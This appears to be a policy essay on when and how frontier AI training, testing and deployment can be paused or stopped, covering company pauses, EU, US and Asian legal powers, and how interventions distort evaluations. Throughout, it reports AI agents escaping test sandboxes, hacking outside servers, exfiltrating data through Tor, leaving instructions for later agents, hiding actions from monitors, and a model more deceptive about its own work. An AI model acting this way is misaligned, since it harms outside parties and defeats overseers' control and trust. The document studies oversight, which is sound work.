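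American drug law sets different defaults for testing a drug and selling it. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after submitting its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency orders it to wait. But it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. A first trial exposes few people and the agency can halt it later, while a drug on general sale can harm many people before anyone notices.

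A similar division would suit AI. In the earlier example, stopping was worthwhile above a 3.2% chance of danger if the harm was permanent, but the threshold rose to 25% if the developer could repair nine tenths of the harm. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and its evaluation result is late, publication of its weights should therefore wait for the result, but a small trial from which the developer can withdraw the model need not.

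Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block the deployment of a model that failed its tests or reverse a deployment that had already happened. Khan calls this a sharply different answer. The power to reverse a deployment would reduce the danger of getting test results late, but only for models that still run on the developer's machines.

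### OpenAI's pauses

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning for models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had strong evidence for stopping. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that OpenAI's containment did not work, and the company already suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level.

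OpenAI restarted the largest run four days before concluding that Astra was indeed Critical. It therefore more likely restarted the run because it judged that its controls had improved than because it had found its models less capable than feared. Better controls can be a sound reason to lift a hold, as in the worked example, but outsiders had little way to check for them because the METR and Redwood investigation had not covered the company's response.

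The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. Unlike the responders in June, it treated a single confirmed escape as enough reason to stop so much work, even though it reported containing the incident.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. These tests and repairs were a better basis for a restart than the single repair in July.

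OpenAI concluded from these tests only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. A difficult route might remain, or an easy one that the monitors would detect, so the case for restarting depended heavily on the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

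OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so outsiders could object to the company's reasons only after three weeks of training. If the company had published its evidence before restarting, critics would have had a chance to find a mistake in time to change the decision.

Also in September, OpenAI made a separate decision to cancel the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without permission. OpenAI still hoped to use the same underlying model for further training. The company made the decision to cancel on its own, based on internal tests.

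Comparing a new model with the last one is a practical way to set a threshold, because nobody has to define an acceptable amount of deception. It will catch a sudden deterioration, as it did here. But releasing a bad model would lower the standard for the next one, and if each model could be slightly worse than the last, the standard would decline without any single release looking alarming. Adding a fixed minimum standard would prevent this.

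### A hold before training continues

On 28 September, with its most capable models still paused, OpenAI proposed a more general rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under the proposal, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Training would reach a hold point, where the training team would have to show why it was safe to continue.

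The Indian Express lists some of the things such a case should cover. Developers should use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own test environments, store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and have a monitoring system that can alert a person on duty and pause the run automatically. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

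By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its reviews between stages. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and board committee "may" examine these decisions, the kind of wording Stelling and colleagues objected to. If the people who want to continue training also judge the argument for continuing, the hold point adds paperwork and some discipline but little independence.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that safety cases are the right way to slow development at present, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland also expects decisions about blocking particular models to remain contested, because the science of assessing their risks is immature. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a long technical argument. But it would restrict safe and dangerous work alike,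 so it complements holds on particular models rather than replacing them.

### Anthropic's halts and delays

Anthropic stopped some of its work in the summer after another company's accident, the Hugging Face attack, prompted it to search its own transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described the break-ins the company found. According to its post of 31 August, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and later resumed part of the work. An accident at one developer would be a sensible trigger for a review at all the others, since they use similar models and test environments.

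Anthropic made the decisions to stop and restart, and no outside evaluator had employee-like access to the company at the time. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two further measures. The company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

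Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed pretraining because it had raised the standards it required before training a new generation, and wanted time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

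Lifland's model of AI progress suggests that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued during it. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. But postponing capabilities is only one possible benefit. The delay was valuable if it prevented a thief from using one of those security flaws to steal the next model's weights, even if that model's abilities arrived on almost the same date.

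*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, is more suspicious. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. It also notes that Anthropic told investors in a filing on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, that there would be a delay of more than a month. Since false statements to investors carry legal risk, the blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

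Embedded evaluators could answer part of this complaint if Anthropic showed them the training schedule and the standards it had set. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that such evaluators can verify whether it is keeping its safety commitments, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

The 14-day wait is simpler because it ends on a known date. According to マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait gives human researchers time to examine a new model before it contributes to the next one. Anthropic may still use the model for security and safety research during that time, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. This exemption is sensible but hard to enforce, because work such as building better tools for finding faults in a model's reasoning could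 serve safety research and help make the next model more capable.

A fixed period also allows release before the evaluation is finished, since the researchers may need more than 14 days. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period, so the hold could continue if the examination had raised a serious question. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain.

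### Lifting a stop

Laws offer little guidance on when stopped work may resume. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia. Perez found that only seven had binding requirements to stop, and that none of the forty fully specified what developers must preserve during a stop or when operation may restart.

The conditions for lifting a stop should be set before the stop, or at the latest when it is ordered. Otherwise the developer can declare itself satisfied when it is convenient, or a temporary stop can continue for months because nobody knows what would end it. The conditions should address the cause as well as the symptom. OpenAI's restart in July did not address both.

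A period without escapes after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked unless it includes many runs. If one run in 1,000 escaped before the repair, testers would need about 3,000 independent runs without an escape to show with 95% confidence that the rate was now lower. Deliberate attempts to break out, like those OpenAI arranged in September, can expose a remaining weakness much sooner. The developer can also restart in steps, beginning with a few closely watched runs and stopping again at the first escape. The US government similarly restored access to Anthropic's withdrawn models in stages, after the company trained a filter to block the known way around the models' safeguards.

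The person who decides when to lift the hold should not have a deadline that depends on it. For a large training run, a board committee could make the decision after reading a written opinion from an embedded evaluator. If the committee published its reasons on the day of the restart, outsiders could at least compare them with what happened next.

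## Who may order a stop, and the measures short of one

A company's board can order a stop only inside its own company. Among public authorities, the European Commission has the most detailed powers over frontier models, under the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### The European Union's powers in order

Articles 90 to 93 of the Act provide for measures ranging from an expert warning to the removal of a model from the market. The Commission adopted procedural rules in July 2026 that add an emergency power. Several of these provisions concern "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU.

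| Power | What it requires | Possible before an evaluation is complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk | Yes |
| Information request (Article 91) | A need to assess whether the developer complies | Yes |
| The Commission's own evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Yes, the developer's tests need not be finished |
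| Request for mitigation (Article 93) | Serious, substantiated concern arising from the Commission's evaluation | No |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Apparently |
| Interim measures (procedural rules) | Urgency, and a first finding that the developer broke the Act | Yes |

The alerts come from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission recruited to help enforce the Act. According to the Commission's *Article 90*, a page of its online guide to the law, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk. A confirmed escape from a test environment could meet that standard before anyone had measured the model's abilities. But an alert must set out the facts and reasons, and rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require a majority of the panel, at least 31 members, to support it. The panel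 therefore needs a fast way to vote to be useful in an emergency. The Commission may act on an alert but does not have to.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's safety documentation, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a danger. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

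In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission was still gathering information three months after its first requests. That pace may be reasonable for judging a company's safeguards, but it is too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted one weekend.

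The next power is to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this where the developer's information is insufficient, or where the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. In the second case, the office does not have to wait for the developer's answers or an alert from the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules and lets the Commission demand source code, weights and access to the machines that run the model, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such access, which embedded evaluators have to negotiate for.

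The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Few people outside the companies have tested frontier models, and many of them did so under agreements with the developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the measures the Commission may request. These requests are close to orders, because a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The wording makes a mild measure harder to request than a drastic one. The Commission may request mitigation, such as better safeguards, only after its own evaluation has raised a serious concern, but it may request a restriction, withdrawal or recall whenever that is "necessary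 and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence before accepting that a recall met this standard, but the text does not require a completed evaluation.

Mitigation can also come sooner if a developer offers commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make those commitments binding. A developer that fears a recall has good reason to offer them early.

The clearest interim power is in Article 5(3) of the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that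 the evidence supports one on first examination. The rules set no maximum length for such a measure and no conditions for lifting it.

This power requires a breach of the law as well as danger, so the Commission could not use it against a dangerous model whose developer had done everything the Act requires. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious danger will often suggest a breach, but the Commission would still have to argue that there was one. A developer might also object that the Commission gave itself this power in rules about procedure. Those rules rest on parts of the Act that authorise arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

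A more serious limit is the exemption for research. Article 2(8), as Apollo Research quotes it, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Apollo also considers it unclear how the Act treats general-purpose models that a company uses only internally. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission can use the Act to investigate an escape but not to prevent the first one.

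### The United States

The US government took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 with an export-control directive, because it had no law designed for stopping AI models. A week earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14,409, which provides for voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days. Under section 3(c), which Perez quotes, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing AI models. The order's firmest enforcement provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so prosecutors can use it only after the harm has occurred.

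The Commerce Department's testing centre cannot block a model itself, but voluntary arrangements can still delay a release. Later in June, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It complied under protest and released the model in July. Perez attributes the government's leverage to testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024 and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. OpenAI had also just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline, which may have made it more willing to comply.

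California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely on reporting and audits. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but only 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Perez concludes that state AI statutes create duties to report, assess or disclose, but no power to halt a system. A state that wants to stop a model therefore has to get a court order.

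In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could overrule its auditor without breaking the law.

Congress has considered stronger powers. A member introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model even during development. Perez objects to the idea of a "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like an engineering problem. A law would still have to settle who may use the switch, on what evidence, and who is responsible if the stop is late or mistaken. Both bills will lapse unless the outgoing Congress passes them before the new one convenes in January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to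 surveys that Uuk cites. That may help a new bill, which would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Britain, Asia and Perez's survey

Britain's AI Security Institute has had better access to models than the Commission, though it has no legal power to demand access. By May 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers applied, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without obtaining access. The British institute had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A developer may give access more readily to testers who cannot punish it. But if those testers find something alarming, they have to persuade the developer or a minister to act.

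Several Asian laws provide for stops. Perez notes that a South Korean statute on information technology allows an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent services. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let the authorities suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation. The rules exclude technology not yet offered to the public, so, like the EU's Act, they give an overseer little basis for halting a test inside a company. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities request the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident.

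Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments found only seven with a binding requirement to stop. It covers all these places except Britain by name, along with the wider European rules. Because the count gives a minor guideline the same weight as the AI Act, it is more useful for seeing what lawmakers have neglected than what a particular regulator can do. Even a binding requirement may leave the main questions open. The AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, with a stop button or something similar, but it does not settle in enough detail who should press the button or when.

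Perez proposes that whoever runs an AI agent be required to keep it stoppable at every site where someone could halt it. Authorities would also have emergency power over infrastructure, such as the cloud services that agents run on. That power could have mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, because an order addressed only to OpenAI might not have reached those servers. Perez would also give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence, because the power to stop an agent is of little use to an authority that learns of the danger too late.

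### Evaluators and directors who disagree with management

An embedded evaluator who thinks a company is making a dangerous mistake can argue with management, refuse to endorse the decision, and publish as much as the contract permits, but cannot order a stop. If confidentiality terms allow it, the evaluator might also take the concern to someone with more power. The EU's scientific panel, for instance, may base an alert on information it has gathered on its own initiative, so the evaluator's warning could lead to one.

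Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to begin by publishing who holds each power to stop. Companies would also record every serious challenge before the decision, and whether they accepted, overruled or ignored it. Later, a contract could give an outside supervisor the power to order a stop. Their example is a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from a single station holds the countdown.

Letting any one evaluator stop an evaluation catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose there are four evaluators, the same as the number of organisations in OpenAI's pilot, and they work independently. Each has a 60% chance of noticing a real danger and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe model.

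| Objections needed for a stop | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 34% |
| Two | 82% | 5% |

A company could get much of the benefit of both rules by letting any one evaluator pause the work for a few days while the others examine the evidence, and requiring a second evaluator to object before a longer stop. The evaluators would see much of the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so the second objection would add less than expected from these figures. A veto might also make employees more guarded with the evaluators.

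A company's directors have the authority to overrule its managers. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But directors usually depend on managers for information, and they may find it hard to use their power against a popular chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

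That dispute was about more than safety, and dismissing a chief executive is far more drastic than holding back a model. A committee with a specific power to delay a release can use it without starting a fight over who runs the company. The committee also needs its own source of information, which an embedded evaluator could provide by reporting to it directly. The evaluator would not need a veto.

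### The range of measures

Most of the legal powers concern whether a model may be on the market, but an overseer who sees a warning sign partway through an evaluation can consider many other measures.

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving records | Loss of evidence | Any direct harm |
| More monitoring | Harm slow enough for somebody to interrupt | Harm that is faster than the response |
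| Cutting network access | Attacks on outside systems, and leaks to them | Damage inside the developer's network |
| Limiting users | Misuse by those who lose access | Misuse by those who keep it |
| Delaying release | Misuse by the public, or an irreversible release of the weights | Harm from internal use |
| Pausing training | Escapes during training, and further growth in abilities | Harm from versions that already exist |
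| Withdrawing the model | Further use on the developer's machines | Harm from copies elsewhere |

The measures lower in the table are usually more disruptive, but not always safer. If a model is attacking other companies from inside a laboratory, cutting its network access might stop the attack within minutes, while delaying its release would do nothing to stop it.

An order that looks narrow can have a much wider effect than intended. The June directive barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Before choosing a measure, an overseer should ask the developer whether it can carry out the measure as written.

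### Choosing the mildest measure that is enough

Suppose a developer's employees are using a new model to write code, and the model's evaluation will finish in three weeks. In 2 of 40 test runs, the model has collected passwords and tried to send them to an outside server. Filters blocked both attempts. The model has also introduced errors into the company's code.

An overseer should begin by separating the permanent harm from the rest. Most of the coding errors can wait for the final determination, because the developer can find and correct them. But if the model sent the company's private data or its own weights to an outside server, nobody could be sure of getting them back.

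The overseer should next discard measures that would not prevent the leak. Delaying the public release would not help, because the leak could happen during internal use. Pausing the training of later models would not help either, since employees would continue to use this one. The overseer should still order records preserved immediately, although this would not prevent a leak, because it takes little effort and deleted logs could make every later decision harder.

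Three measures remain. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of causing a leak in the next three weeks, and the leak would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected loss without any intervention is 100 units. The losses caused by each measure, given below, are also for three weeks, and the overseer counts them in full whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

| Measure | Cost | Share of leaks prevented | Expected loss from leaks | Total |
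|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| More monitoring | 5 | 50% | 50 | 55 |
| Cutting the model's outside connections | 20 | 95% | 5 | 25 |
| Suspending all internal use | 150 | 99% | 1 | 151 |

Monitoring is the least burdensome measure, but it leaves half the permanent harm in place because an alert may arrive after the data has gone. Suspending all use prevents only 4 units more harm than cutting the model's outside connections, and it adds 130 units of burden. It would be the better choice if the expected loss without intervention were above 3,250 units rather than 100. The overseer should therefore cut the outside connections and let employees keep using the model.

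The 95% figure is the most likely to be wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet within about a day of cyber evaluations restarting. If cutting the connections prevented less than 65% of leaks, monitoring alone would have the lower total. The developer should try to break through the barrier before relying on it. The overseer should also decide in advance to suspend all use of the model after a single confirmed outside connection.

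Probably no one outside the company could order even this modest measure. The EU's AI Act may not cover internal use, no US agency has a power designed for this, and an embedded evaluator could only recommend it. The company's board could order it if someone told the directors about the two test runs in time.

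## How intervention can damage an evaluation

Cutting the model's outside connections, the best option in the last example, would reduce the danger but also make it harder to measure, because it would change the evaluation that was still running. Before the change, the model tried to send passwords out in 2 of 40 test runs. If it makes no such attempt in the next 40, it may have improved, or it may have found no outside server and given up. The result may also be due to chance, because a model that makes the attempt in 5% of runs has about a 13% chance of making none in 40.

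### Results that no longer compare

AISI made a similar change in 2026, after some agents in a July test used their open internet access to act against real people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later test, which simulates an attack on a company network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview defeated in April. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI ran this test with the internet off. An agent that cannot download tools has a harder task. Because AISI had changed both the simulated network and the agents' internet access, nobody could attribute a difference from its earlier scores to the models alone.

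AISI could still compare models because it also ran an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Zero Energy. Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Retesting an older model is a good way to keep results comparable when test conditions change, provided that the developer keeps that model available. AISI will probably need to do this again soon, because a mistake in the set-up let the models start with more access to the simulated network than intended, and AISI plans to correct it. Astra's perfect score will then be of little use for judging the next model unless AISI runs Astra on the corrected test too.

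Some interventions invalidate more test results than others. When Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 in response to the US directive of June 2026, earlier tests of the safeguards became out of date, but tests of the underlying model with its filters off remained valid. If the government had required Anthropic to retrain the model, both sets of results would have been out of date.

### What a stopped run leaves unmeasured

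In a long test, the most dangerous steps often come last. If an overseer had ended all of Mythos Preview's attempts at AISI's 32-step attack at step 20, AISI would have had no completed attack to report. Stopping a run early also, in effect, reduces its budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate the risk from new models and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

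The reason for stopping a run also affects what the remaining runs can show. AISI lost one of Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy to an unrelated equipment fault, and could fairly leave it out. But suppose a model begins an attack in 6 of 20 runs. An overseer stops 5 of those runs before anyone can tell whether the model would have gone through with the attack, and the model completes it in the sixth. If the testers leave out the 5 stopped runs, they will report 1 attack in 15 runs, or about 7%. The true figure is between 1 in 20 (5%) and 6 in 20 (30%), depending on what would have happened in the stopped runs. The testers should publish that range, although it is much less useful than a single figure.

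Pausing a whole class of tests leaves a larger gap. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and could resume most of its work only at about the end of September. AISI tested Astra before OpenAI began to release it on 3 September, but presumably without the kinds of test it had paused. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations the same summer. AISI and Anthropic both had good reason to stop, since their tests had reached real people and organisations, but they were short of evidence just as the most capable models yet were arriving.

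### What an explanation gives away

Publishing the full reasons for an order can reveal how to misuse the model. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the June directive cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. If the government had published the method on the first day, anyone could have tried it on other companies' models before those companies could block it.

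A full explanation can also make a test less informative. A developer that learns exactly which questions its model failed can train the model on them, and a good score afterwards may reflect only that training. Public explanations also reach later models, because developers collect training data from the web. OpenAI suspected that something similar explained Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

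Saying nothing also has a drawback. While the Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated out of public view for eighteen days, other developers could not check whether their models had the same weakness. An overseer could instead name the type of danger publicly, give the details to security staff at developers whose models are likely to have the same weakness, and hold back some unused test questions for the retest. But those questions run out, and writing equally difficult new ones takes time.

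### Keeping the evidence

Stopping an agent and preserving the evidence of what it did are separate jobs. Agents under test often work on temporary machines. If staff delete those machines in a hurry, they also delete the agents' working files, and shutting a machine down erases anything held only in memory. If somebody at OpenAI had wiped the files where its agents kept Hugging Face's credentials, the company might have taken much longer to trace the break-in to those agents.

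Evidence can also disappear when nobody stops the process that is overwriting it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound. Nobody cut the recorder's power in time, so it recorded over the sound of the emergency.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, in July. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then used software and expert readers to search the records of all 122 runs, and found unsanctioned actions going back three days. AISI also worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what the agents had left there. This was sensible because one agent had left instructions that later agents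 found and used. But removing such material destroys evidence unless someone copies it first.

Researchers learned a good deal from these records after the danger had passed. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic restarted the most serious run from a particular point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. It would have been hard to tell from the original runs alone whether one agent had behaved unusually or the model had a strong tendency to attack. The replays made the second explanation much more likely, at least for an agent that had already reached that point.

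### Less testing and less candour

After one early stop, a developer may test differently next time. Many tests are optional, and the developer decides how hard to look for problems. If an alarming partial result could halt its work, it has a reason to drop some optional tests, share results with outsiders later, or withdraw access it gave voluntarily. This can happen without any dishonesty if a manager decides that a test is not worth the risk of delay.

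The power to stop a project may change how evaluators behave. An evaluator who can only report may mention a faint suspicion to an engineer, who can explain or investigate it. If the same remark could halt an expensive training run, the evaluator may keep quiet until the evidence is stronger, and the engineer may consult a lawyer before answering.

A company can ignore an evaluator that has no power over it, but may show fewer models to one that does. Suppose an evaluator recognises every dangerous model it sees. Without the power to stop anything, it sees every dangerous model, but developers act on only 60% of its warnings. With that power, every warning takes effect, but developers show it fewer models. The power prevents more harm only if the evaluator still sees more than 60% of the dangerous models. A law could require developers to show it every model, but requiring employees to volunteer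 their concerns would be much harder.

Aviation has long faced this problem. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake there, but the warning had not spread beyond their own airline. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no authority over them, began collecting the reports and removing the names. The FAA agreed not to use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

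Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that made it an offence for people in aviation not to report mistakes and protected them from punishment for what they reported. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the year before the law to more than 900 in its first year. The controllers were presumably no more prone to error than before, so under the old system they had reported almost none of their mistakes.

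A friendly relationship with a regulator can also go wrong. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that 46 of its aircraft had missed mandatory inspections for cracks. An airline that disclosed a problem and fixed it immediately could normally avoid a fine. But Southwest kept flying some of the aircraft for another week, and an FAA supervisor who was close to the airline allowed it, so the disclosure achieved little in that time. Six of the aircraft turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

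The Danish approach, which penalises silence and protects honest reports, looks like the best model for AI, but it may work less well there. A controller who reports a mistake can usually return to work the next day, whereas a developer that reports an escape may lose weeks of training. Protection from fines doesn't prevent that loss, which may be the developer's main reason for keeping quiet. In October 2026 a new US government task force said that AI developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers will be more willing to comply if an incident they report promptly generally leads to a narrower stop than one the government discovers itself.

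The record of AI testing agreements is short. AISI got access to Mythos before the European Commission did, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so AISI's expertise and older relationships may explain this as much as any fear of punishment. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in July to Mythos 5, and Anthropic still took part in a joint review of the incident, which appeared in October. This suggests that a developer can tolerate an evaluator who publishes embarrassing findings, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been as helpful if AISI could have halted its training.

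### Washington's request and AISI

A government can also interrupt another body's testing. In April 2024 AISI announced that the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

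Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, but The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

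The American reason has some merit. A new model may find unrepaired flaws in software, and every group that receives it is another possible source of a leak. AISI's agents had also acted outside the bounds of a test in July, though the official did not mention that. But the policy does not seem to have been consistent. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and AISI was still able to test it.

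The request came when AISI had more reason to test Mythos 5's successor than almost any other model, because Mythos 5 had been responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in July. Without access, AISI could not independently check whether Anthropic had reduced the behaviour. Meanwhile, selected American organisations could already use Mythos 5.1 and continued to do so, although an overseer worried about a model would normally restrict its use and keep testing it.

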